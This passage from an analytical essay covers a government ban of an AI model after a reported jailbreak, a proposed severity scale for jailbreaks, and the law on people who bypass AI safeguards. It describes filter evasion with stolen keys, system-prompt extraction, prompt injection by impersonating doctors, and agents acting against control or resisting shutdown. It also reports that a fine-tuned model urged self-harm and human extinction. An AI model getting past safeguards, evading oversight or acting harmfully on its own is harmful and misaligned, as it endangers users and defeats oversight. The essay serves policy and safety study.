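Anthropic nevertheless rated the whole finding as minor and called it routine defensive work. Its best evidence is its report that all eight of the other models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, an order aimed at foreign nationals couldn't have kept this capability from them.

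However, the test covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, which may be less than the jailbreak could have produced. A careful researcher who gets past a safeguard may stop at a fairly harmless example. To rule out a larger danger, someone would have to try the jailbreak on tasks that weaker models fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it gives no results from such tasks.

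The government's letter to Anthropic contained no specific details of the national security concern. According to CNAS, the administration attributed the jailbreak report to a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS also writes that officials had heard of successful jailbreaks by Amazon and several other companies, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. By that account, Anthropic's response mattered as well as the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence, which would have made a quick fix difficult. However, the company had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive.

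Officials also had some reason to think the Amazon report was not an isolated case. According to Anthropic's safety documentation for Fable 5, cited by CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked on only a limited range of requests.

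Anthropic objected more broadly that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a strong argument if the standard was that any jailbreak justifies a recall, because the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025. The argument is weaker if the government was treating Fable 5 as a special case. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A weakness in the safeguards matters more when the model behind them is more dangerous, so officials could reasonably have been stricter with Fable 5 than with an ordinary chatbot.

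By June 15, security experts were publicly urging the government to lift the ban. About 100 of them signed a letter saying it hurt defenders. The Mythos 5 suspension best supports their case, because Anthropic had given that model to trusted organizations for defensive work, and the Amazon report described a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards. Even the first organizations to regain access had gone two weeks without the model. Attackers could still use the other models that had matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's test. Nobody knows how many flaws went unfixed because of the ban.

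Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that requires a transparent process and technical evidence. CNAS was less willing to accept Anthropic's assessment of severity, but it also concluded that the government needed a standing procedure.

### What the repair cost programmers

The new classifier's success rate of over 99% applies only to the reported technique. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

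Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic says that this assessment also covered the old safeguards. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. If Anthropic is right, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. It is unclear whether they reached that view before or after the ban.

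When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request now goes to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration. So if Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was minor, the classifier adds little protection against what Amazon's researchers obtained. It could still be worthwhile if it also blocks related requests on which Fable 5 would do much better than Opus 4.8.

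This protection gives programmers more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many more. Fable 5 already had a wider safety margin than earlier models, and many users had complained about its blocks before the ban. Anthropic had also begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, a policy that it said had real downsides with customers.

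The blocks also affected professional security work. SecurityBrief UK noted in July that many of the restricted actions are part of ordinary security testing, such as penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its own systems. Anthropic said it would block such work until it could better limit access to trusted users.

By November it had made some progress. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced new versions of both models and invited organizations doing beneficial security or biomedical work to apply for Mythos through recently expanded verification programs. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%.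 If those two subjects account for nearly all blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity.

Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary for safety. But the comparison is with Fable 5.1, so it doesn't show whether programmers have regained everything they lost in July.

FAR.AI, an outside group, tested Fable 5 a few weeks after its return. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 only after the repair, so the result can't show whether the June safeguards were good enough. It does suggest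 that a government worried about how easily people can misuse AI could have found weaker safeguards in some other models.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic outlined a way of scoring jailbreaks when it announced Fable's return, and published a fuller draft within days. It is developing the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has long given companies and governments a shared way to describe how bad a software flaw is.

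The scale has four axes. CNAS had proposed its own four-part assessment on June 26, and the two overlap considerably.

| CJS axis | Low score | High score | Closest CNAS criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with existing tools | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | Unlocks: how dangerous the material is |
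| Breadth | The technique works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack | Universality |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Diffusion, in part |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public | Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it |

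CNAS's remaining criterion, depth, distinguishes jailbreaks that work for one exchange from those that last through a long conversation or agent task. This distinction is useful for hacking, because an intrusion takes many steps. The CJS scale has no direct counterpart to depth.

Anthropic adds the scores on the four axes to get one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

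Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak revealed one devastating flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no quick way to stop the jailbreak, or because it becomes much worse when combined with another.

Capability gain is the most important axis and probably the hardest to score. The reviewer has to compare the jailbroken model with the scanners, public attack tools and other AI models that attackers already have. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same output goes from valuable to worthless once every scanner can detect the flaw. Mistakes in the output lower the score, since an attacker who has to sort real flaws from false ones is still supplying the expertise. This axis therefore accounts for the jailbreak tax, although Anthropic doesn't use the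 term.

Recent results for Mythos 5.2 suggest what a serious gain might look like. According to Pogorelec, an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were missed by every other leading model it tested. A jailbreak that gave attackers Mythos's full ability would often duplicate what they could get elsewhere, since at least one other model found each of the remaining bugs. But the sixth that only Mythos found would be dangerous, because defenders who relied on the other models would not know about those bugs.

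It is less clear whether the comparison should include other companies' jailbroken models. If attackers can jailbreak a rival model for under $300, they can in practice use its dangerous abilities. Counting those abilities would be realistic, but one company's poor safeguards would then lower the severity scores of other companies' failures. The draft refers to publicly deployed tools but does not settle this question.

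The scale also separates hacking expertise from skill with AI. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a beginner. Ease of weaponization depends on how good someone has to be at prompting to turn a known jailbreak into an attack. A jailbreak could score high on one and low on the other. For example, it might require a very skilled prompter but produce work that impresses the best hackers.

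### Two invented cases

Suppose somebody posts a jailbreak on a popular forum. It works on the first try and gets a model to list flaws in an old version of shop software. Free scanners already find all those flaws.

Now suppose a university team spends six months developing a jailbreak and tells only the model's developer about it. The jailbroken model finds unknown flaws in many kinds of hospital software and produces working attacks that would take experts weeks to build. Each result takes many attempts by someone who is very good with AI.

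| Axis | Forum jailbreak | University jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4, the maximum |
| Breadth | No score needed | High |
| Ease of weaponization | No score needed | Low |
| Discoverability | No score needed | 0 |
| Level | CJS-0 | The level its total gives, or higher if reviewers raise it |

The forum jailbreak gets the lowest level even if thousands of people use it. This makes sense as a measure of danger, because those users gain nothing they couldn't get from a scanner. The developer should still investigate, because a method that gets past the safeguards for a trivial request may also get past them for a serious one. If it does, its breadth and capability gain would need new scores.

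The university jailbreak could endanger patients, but its secrecy and difficulty lower its total score. The lower score is reasonable while only the team and the developer know about the jailbreak, though reviewers could still raise the level because of the severity of the output. If the team's notes leaked, discoverability would go from zero to the maximum, even though neither the model nor the jailbreak had changed. A severity score therefore needs a date, and someone has to keep checking whether it is still correct.

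The scale would have been little help with some other dangerous results. GAO's testers, for example, obtained feasible plans for an explosives attack, which involves no hacking. Anthropic's draft also leaves out fraud that doesn't involve hacking, although a widely shared jailbreak for fraud could cost many people money.

### Developers as their own graders

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style severity rating for jailbreaks. The Forum is an AI safety industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its proposal grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, criteria that closely match parts of Anthropic's draft. The clearest change is that the idea, which Anthropic drafted during a dispute over its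 own product, is now proposed by an industry group that includes its main competitors.

A common scale makes it harder for a company to choose a flattering definition each time a jailbreak appears. Anthropic did that, or came close to it, in June. When SecurityWeek asked about a different researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, a spokesperson said a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Yet Anthropic's June 30 post includes "minor" jailbreaks, which give little or no such help. The researcher's finding may well have been unimportant, since getting past the model's own refusals leaves the classifiers in place. But under the CJS scale, Anthropic would have had to call it a jailbreak, give it a low score and explain the score, instead of saying it wasn't a jailbreak.

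The industry's involvement does little to answer the objection that developers are grading their own failures. A high score can lead to bad publicity, an expensive repair or, after June, a government ban. Anthropic had all of these reasons to rate the Amazon jailbreak as minor, and it also ran the comparison with other models. If every weaker model could match what Fable 5 did, the capability gain and the CJS level were both zero, but a biased choice of comparison tasks could produce the same result.

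People who report jailbreaks say such disagreements are common. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how severe they are, and that developers decide for themselves when to update safeguards, with no guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI has good contacts at these companies, so researchers without such contacts can probably expect a weaker response.

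Some of the scale's rules limit this bias. Reviewers can't use their discretion to lower a level once they have calculated it, but this helps less than it seems to because they also choose the scores that go into the calculation. Discoverability is a particular problem because a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for it. A developer that pays for reports can require confidentiality, and so lower a weakness's severity rating without fixing it. Secrecy reduces the immediate risk, but only until somebody else finds the same jailbreak.

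Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of scoring software flaws with CVSS, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organization decide what to do about it. The CJS scale is an attempt to do parts of all three systems' jobs with one number. Discoverability and ease of weaponization mostly indicate how soon an attack might come, while capability gain indicates how bad it would be. A single level doesn't distinguish a mild problem that will happen tomorrow from a terrible one that may never happen, even though a developer might handle them differently. Publishing the four scores along with the level would largely solve this.

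Software scores are also easier for outsiders to check. Once a flaw is public, anyone with the technical details can calculate a CVSS score and challenge the vendor's. Developers and researchers usually keep the text of a serious jailbreak secret, so most outsiders can't test it themselves and would have to trust the developer or an evaluator with access.

Developers need to be involved in grading because they have the usage records, know how the safeguards work and can test a reported jailbreak within hours. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. Waiting for an outside committee before acting would be worse. The case for an outside grader is much stronger for decisions about what to tell the government and the public, because these are less urgent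 and give the developer more reason to be lenient with itself.

CNAS would give that role to CAISI and the National Security Agency. The two agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test it on models across the industry, assess the risk and decide when it was safe to disclose. The response could be a patch, identity checks or, in the worst cases, a shutdown. With this process, government testers could have run Anthropic's comparison with weaker models themselves before the Commerce Department acted. The agencies would need enough staff to do this in days, and they would have their own interests. The NSA, for example, gathers foreign intelligence and might want to keep a useful jailbreak secret.

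The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. The body could still check its members' scores if it had independent staff and access to the jailbreaks. As a simple trial, developers and government testers could separately score the same confidential set of jailbreaks, then publish how often the developers gave the lower score.

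## What the law says about people who jailbreak

The US government directive that took Fable 5 offline went to Anthropic, not to the researchers who had found the jailbreak. Very little legislation addresses jailbreakers themselves, so lawyers have to apply older rules on hacking, copyright, contracts and fraud. There are three separate legal questions: whether the jailbreak itself is unlawful, whether it breaches the user's contract with the provider, and whether the user commits a crime with the output.

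### One fraudulent message

Suppose a user in the United States, logged in to a paid chatbot account in their own name, jailbreaks the chatbot to write a fake bank email requesting money. The user then sends the email to a hundred strangers.

Sending a scam email that a jailbroken AI helped write is the clearest crime. Federal wire fraud law covers schemes to get money by deception that use interstate electronic communications, even if they fail. A prosecutor wouldn't need to mention the jailbreak, because the email would be just as criminal if the user had written it without AI.

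The jailbreak almost certainly also breaches the provider's terms. Whether it violates hacking or copyright law is unsettled, but it probably doesn't if the person only typed prompts. These answers would change if the details of the example were slightly different.

| What the user does | Hacking and copyright law | Contract with the provider | Crime in using the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks their own account and keeps the draft | Unsettled, probably no violation | Breach | Usually none |
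| Jailbreaks their own account and sends the email | Unsettled, probably no violation | Breach | Fraud |
| Gets the draft without a jailbreak and sends it | No violation from the prompt | Breach, because providers forbid fraud | Fraud |
| Gets in with a stolen customer key, then sends the email | Probably a violation | The user may have no contract to breach | Fraud |

### Terms of service

Microsoft's customer agreement for its cloud services forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations" in a product, as quoted in the company's *Amended Complaint* (2025) against a group of jailbreakers. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its protective measures, and Google's prohibited-use policy forbids them to circumvent its safety filters. Anthropic's usage policy is a little narrower, forbidding users to bypass restrictions to get harmful output unless Anthropic has approved the use.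 A chemistry student who gets past a mistaken refusal might therefore breach OpenAI's terms but not Anthropic's.

Microsoft says it uses software to look for harmful content and patterns of abuse on the service through which it offers OpenAI's models, and that employees may review what the software flags. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end access if the customer doesn't, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring. These steps suit business customers, who may not know what their own users are doing. Someone with a personal chatbot account may not get the same chance to respond.

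Some companies act much faster. Midjourney banned a researcher twice after he reported that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted images. It then banned the two further accounts he created to finish the project, and kept the subscription fees. The Chinese company Baidu suspended the accounts of researchers who repeatedly tried to jailbreak its chatbot, Ernie, so they had to limit that part of their study.

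A provider could also sue for breach of contract, but it would normally have to show what it lost, and it loses almost nothing from one person's rude story or failed experiment. Closing the account is cheaper than suing and takes effect at once. The terms of use can also matter in other disputes. For example, OpenAI argued that Adam Raine had broken them.

### Hacking law

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its supporters in Congress cited *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military supercomputer (McLaughlin, 2024). The Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access, and it lets victims sue.

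In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a license plate in a database for money did not violate the Act, because he had a valid login. The Court treated access as a gate that is either up or down for a given user. On this reading, a person who pays for a chatbot and types into it has access even if the provider objects to the prompt, so the bank-email user hasn't hacked anything.

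An article in Lawfare, however, argues that manipulating an AI system can be a crime under the Act, though it allows that some manipulation may be acceptable as protected speech or security research. A lawyer could argue that a safeguard is a gate closed to certain requests, and that the jailbreaker goes through it. This argument is more persuasive when the safeguard protects something specific, such as another customer's data or the provider's confidential instructions to the model. When the model simply writes a new paragraph that it was supposed to decline to write, it is hard to say what the user has accessed.

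The legal risk rises after a company bans a user. A federal appeals court held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. A jailbreaker who opens a new account after a ban may be in a similar position, even if using the first account was legal.

OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, filed three lawsuits that gave courts a chance to decide whether prompts can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accused a competitor, Pathway Medical, of violating the CFAA, copyright law and its contract. OpenEvidence filed similar suits against Doximity and Veracity Health that June. According to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, OpenEvidence alleged that Doximity's engineers had posed as doctors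 to get OpenEvidence's system to reveal proprietary code.

Two of the three suits ended without a ruling on that question. OpenEvidence dropped the first after Doximity bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025) and settled another (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). Even a ruling in the remaining case, involving Doximity, might not clarify much for ordinary users, because a court could decide it on the false identities or the trade secrets without addressing jailbreaking.

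### The copyright rule against circumvention

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. It also forbids trafficking in tools for doing so. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can exempt certain uses from the ban on circumvention. The final rule in the Federal Register (2024) renewed exemptions for jailbreaking smartphones, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers.

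In the same proceeding, researchers and their allies asked for an exemption to test AI systems for bias, sexual content, copyright infringement and other unwanted output. The Librarian refused, but for a reason that mostly favors people who jailbreak AI. The Copyright Office thought they probably didn't need an exemption.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) found that refusal training, hidden safety instructions and filters don't effectively control access under the statute. A measure does so only if, in its ordinary operation, a person must apply some information, process or treatment, such as a password, to get in. These safeguards require no such step, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts will get an answer without one. Even if they did count, the Office doubted that a jailbreak prompt circumvents them, since the system processes it like any other prompt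 and nothing in the record showed that it removes or disables the safeguard. A jailbreaker's trouble comes from the provider's terms. The Office reached similar conclusions about retraining a model until its safety training weakens, and about opening a new account after a ban.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, agreed with most of this. But it argued that using a jailbreak to obtain a model's system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, does circumvent a technical measure. This is reasonable, since those instructions already exist and the model was trained not to reveal them. The fraudulent bank email, by contrast, didn't exist until the user asked for it.

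The Office's position helps researchers but does not bind judges. Suzy Wilson, an official there, told reporters that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and that the decision was not a judgment on it, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that researchers threatened under section 1201 may now be able to call the threat baseless, but they still have no exemption to rely on. The decision also does not protect them under the CFAA.

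Two later rulings, neither about jailbreaking, suggest how a court might think about safeguards. In an *Opinion and Order* (2025), a federal court dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's circumvention claim against OpenAI over robots.txt, a file that site owners use to ask automated programs not to copy their pages. By contrast, Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a ruling that let Reddit pursue a circumvention claim over SearchGuard. The court classed SearchGuard as an access control because it blocks people from content, though it doesn't limit what they do with content they already have.

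The law evidently gives a request to stay out less protection than a barrier. A model's own refusal is more like a request, because rewording a question may be enough to change the answer. A classifier that cuts off an answer halfway looks more like a barrier, and classifiers have become much more important since the Office reviewed its evidence in 2024. But a classifier usually blocks dangerous text rather than copyrighted work, so section 1201 would still fit poorly.

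### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The most important lawsuit so far over bypassed AI safeguards is Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft filed it in Virginia in December 2024 against ten unidentified people and later named four of them: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam.

Microsoft alleges that in late July 2024 it discovered a group using stolen API keys to generate prohibited images. The keys belonged to several Microsoft customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The group used them to reach OpenAI's image generator through Microsoft's servers, and built software that let less skilled people do the same and helped them avoid Microsoft's content filters. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group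 resold its access with detailed instructions for producing harmful material, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft puts the output at thousands of harmful images.

Microsoft made seven legal claims.

| Claim | What Microsoft says the defendants did |
|---|---|
| CFAA | Entered its computers without authorization and caused at least $5,000 in losses |
| DMCA, circumvention | Got past the measures that control access to its copyrighted software |
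| DMCA, trafficking | Supplied other people with tools for doing so |
| Lanham Act (trademarks) | Spread images whose hidden data named Microsoft as the source |
| RICO (racketeering) | Ran a continuing enterprise based on wire fraud and stolen access codes |
| Trespass to chattels | Interfered with its computers |
| Tortious interference | Drained the accounts of customers who had contracts with it |

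For each of its two DMCA claims, Microsoft can ask for $200 to $2,500 per violation. It alleges at least 2,500 violations, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim.

Microsoft got quick results, mainly against the group's infrastructure. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, and Microsoft seized a website central to the operation. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists news of the seizure on January 10, 2025. Some members then turned on one another, and several people emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Members also posted the lawyers' personal information online. By February 2025, Microsoft was preparing to refer people to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. It had dropped its claims against a suspect in Illinois to avoid complicating any criminal case.

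Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations that runs to June 2026, says the case cut off the group's revenue. The entry mentions no arrests, convictions or damages, which may mean there were none, since other entries report arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt.

The case is a weak precedent for someone who only types prompts into their own account. Early orders of this kind let a plaintiff stop apparent harm before trial, so they don't settle whether each legal theory is right. The case also centers on the stolen keys. Microsoft sued three of the defendants, whom it knows only as residents of Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, for unauthorized access, even though they apparently made nothing that broke its content rules. A paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot, by contrast, has permission to use the system but gets a prohibited result.

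In one sentence of the complaint, Microsoft alleges that the defendants circumvented the normal operation of its content filters and so reached parts of its software they otherwise couldn't have. It also describes the filters as copyrighted creative works. If a court adopted this theory, section 1201 would cover some jailbreaks by ordinary users, even without a stolen key. The theory is hard to reconcile with what the Copyright Office had written months earlier. Microsoft didn't need the theory to win orders against people who had stolen access, so the orders are little evidence that a judge would accept it.

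### Sexual images of real people

Creating or sharing sexual images of real people can be a crime whether or not the user got past a safeguard. The rules differ in whom they apply to and when an offense occurs.

| Law | Users | AI developers | Online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | Bound if they publish an intimate image without consent, or threaten to | Not bound simply for making the model | Must remove reported images within 48 hours |
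| Offenses in England and Wales | Bound if they create, request or share such an image | Not the main target of these offenses | Have separate duties under the Online Safety Act |
| EU ban in the AI Act (from December 2, 2026) | Purely personal use falls outside the Act's duties | Bound if they supply a prohibited system | Bound if they supply or professionally use one |

The Take It Down Act covers realistic AI-made images as well as photographs. For images of adults, it applies when the publisher intends harm or the image causes harm, among other conditions. It doesn't punish a user for generating an image and keeping it private. Removal duties for platforms took effect in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces them.

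Parliament went further in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it an offense in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. A user who jailbreaks an image generator to make a nude image of a colleague without consent can therefore commit a crime even if no one else sees it. In the United States, the federal Act doesn't apply if the user keeps the image private, though a state law might.

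The EU ban, aimed at "nudification" apps, also covers AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children. The AI Act mostly regulates companies and professional users, so it leaves private individuals to national criminal law. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives EU countries until June 2027 to make it a crime to create fake sexual images of people and make them public without consent. The ban has been in force for only a few days, so there are no decisions yet on how it applies to developers of general chatbots when a jailbreak produces a prohibited image that their system would normally refuse to make.

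These laws can apply even to people who test safeguards in good faith. British law makes it a crime to create sexual images of children, including realistic computer-made ones, so someone who tests whether a safeguard can be beaten may commit an offense if the test succeeds. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to run such tests. The amendment would not protect a hobbyist who investigates alone, which seems right for material this harmful.

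### The case for a safe harbor

A safe harbor is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith researchers from bans or lawsuits. In the best-known proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a legal promise not to sue over good-faith research and a technical promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar note in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that the 23 experts behind the paper were concerned about how the hacking law applies to systems like ChatGPT.

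Longpre and a larger group extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed standard reports for AI flaws, company programs that accept reports of many kinds of flaws and protect the people who submit them, and a central body to pass reports to every affected developer. The jailbreak clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would do a similar job.

Supporters say the present uncertainty deters useful work. The Hacking Policy Council lobbies for legal protection of security research. Its *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) treats the many signatures on a letter from researchers as a sign that a chilling effect is likely, though signatures don't show how much work was lost. The Copyright Office wasn't convinced. It found no specific example of research that anyone had abandoned because of section 1201, and it pointed to several studies in which researchers had jailbroken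 ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots without apparent trouble. The lack of examples is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers seldom publish anything about studies they decided not to run.

Nearly all the documented setbacks are account suspensions, such as those at Baidu and Midjourney. An exemption from copyright law wouldn't have prevented those, as the Office noted, because the companies control their own platforms. There is therefore better evidence for the half of Longpre and colleagues' proposal that asks companies to stop banning good-faith researchers than for the half about lawsuits. Legal risk may still matter a lot to a graduate student who can't afford a lawyer, even when the chance of a suit is tiny. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) covers hacking, copyright, circumvention and contract law as separate risks,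 so protection under one doesn't remove the others.

The main objection to a safe harbor is that it could shelter bad actors. Someone caught extracting weapons instructions could claim to have been testing the model, and a company that had promised not to ban testers might hesitate to close the account. This danger is real if protection depends only on people's stated motives, but much smaller if it depends on conduct the company can check, such as reporting the weakness promptly, taking no more dangerous material than the report requires and keeping it private. Such a safe harbor wouldn't protect the sender of the fraudulent bank email, because defrauding strangers isn't research. The harder case is someone who reports the jailbreak but also keeps the dangerous answer. Companies can't tell from that person's conduct what they will do later, so they have good reason to require vetting in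 advance for the most dangerous subjects.

The Copyright Office also worried that exempting some jailbreaks might imply that all the others violate section 1201, when they probably don't. A badly drafted safe harbor could thus leave people outside it worse off than before.

Government and companies have only partly adopted protections for people who test AI systems. The Justice Department has a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the CFAA, but a company can still sue, and someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias may not count as a security researcher. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the department was exploring protection for people who disclose flaws in AI after the 2024 rulemaking. The Librarian of Congress urged Congress to take up the matter, but Congress does not appear to have passed a general safe harbor since. Anthropic's program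 for reporting cyber jailbreaks has some of the features researchers want, but it covers only one model and one kind of misuse.

The next change could come from the U.S. Copyright Office (2026), which opened a new round of exemptions in June and published its notice of proposed rulemaking on October 28. The resulting exemptions are due in 2027 and can cover only section 1201, so a provider could still close a researcher's account for breaking its terms.

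## The argument that jailbreaking could lead to loss of human control

A provider can close a jailbreaker's account and a court can punish a fraudster, but neither remedy would help much if people lost control of the AI system. No jailbreak is known to have caused such a loss of control, so the claim that one could do so rests on an argument, and on experiments and incidents relevant to parts of it.

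The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, found that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. It judged that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in some of them, such as working autonomously. Five months later, AI agents in a British government test attacked a real software project without being asked to.

### Four premises and a shorter route

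The argument has four premises:

1. A jailbreak can remove restraints on what an agent does, as well as on what it says.
2. An agent without those restraints may take harmful steps that nobody requested.
3. The agent has enough access and skill to resist being stopped or corrected.
4. People fail to stop it in time.

All four conditions have to hold in the same case. An agent that does something harmful on its own initiative, but only inside a test folder it cannot leave, is just a nuisance.

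As with any other outcome, the jailbreak also has to change what the AI does. This is easy to forget because a frightening story about an AI agent seems to support the argument even when the agent would have done the same without a jailbreak.

A person could also order a jailbroken agent to evade control, for example by telling it to keep itself running after the developer closes the account. The agent could then escape control just by following instructions. This is misuse at first, because the person is still directing the agent. It becomes loss of control once neither the developer nor that person can stop it.

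Altering an open-weight model and running it on private hardware is an easier way to get such an agent than a jailbreak. A jailbreak would help mainly if the plan needed abilities that only the best hosted models have. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and a jailbreak doesn't give anyone a copy of its weights. The developer can therefore end the plan by cutting off access, unless the agent has already stolen the weights or gained access through somebody else's account.

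### Obedient agents

The evidence for the first premise is strong. In the AgentHarm tests, a simple jailbreak removed most of an agent's refusals and left it about as competent as before. But the jailbroken agents then did what the user wanted. Claude Code also largely did what its users wanted in the espionage campaign, in which people chose the targets and approved the major steps. A malicious user can do great harm with an obedient agent but can still tell it to stop.

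Supporters of the argument can reply that the same training may teach an AI system both to refuse harmful requests and to avoid causing harm in general. If so, a jailbreak that weakens one behavior might weaken the other. Research on emergent misalignment provides the best evidence that a narrow change can have such broad effects.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, according to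 *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), so flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause it.

Betley and colleagues compared the model trained on insecure code with versions of GPT-4o trained to accept harmful requests. Those versions complied far more often, but they rarely gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. The model trained on insecure code refused most harmful requests but volunteered harmful ideas. This is direct evidence against the second premise, because it shows that a model can become much more willing to obey bad requests without becoming much more likely to cause harm on its own initiative.

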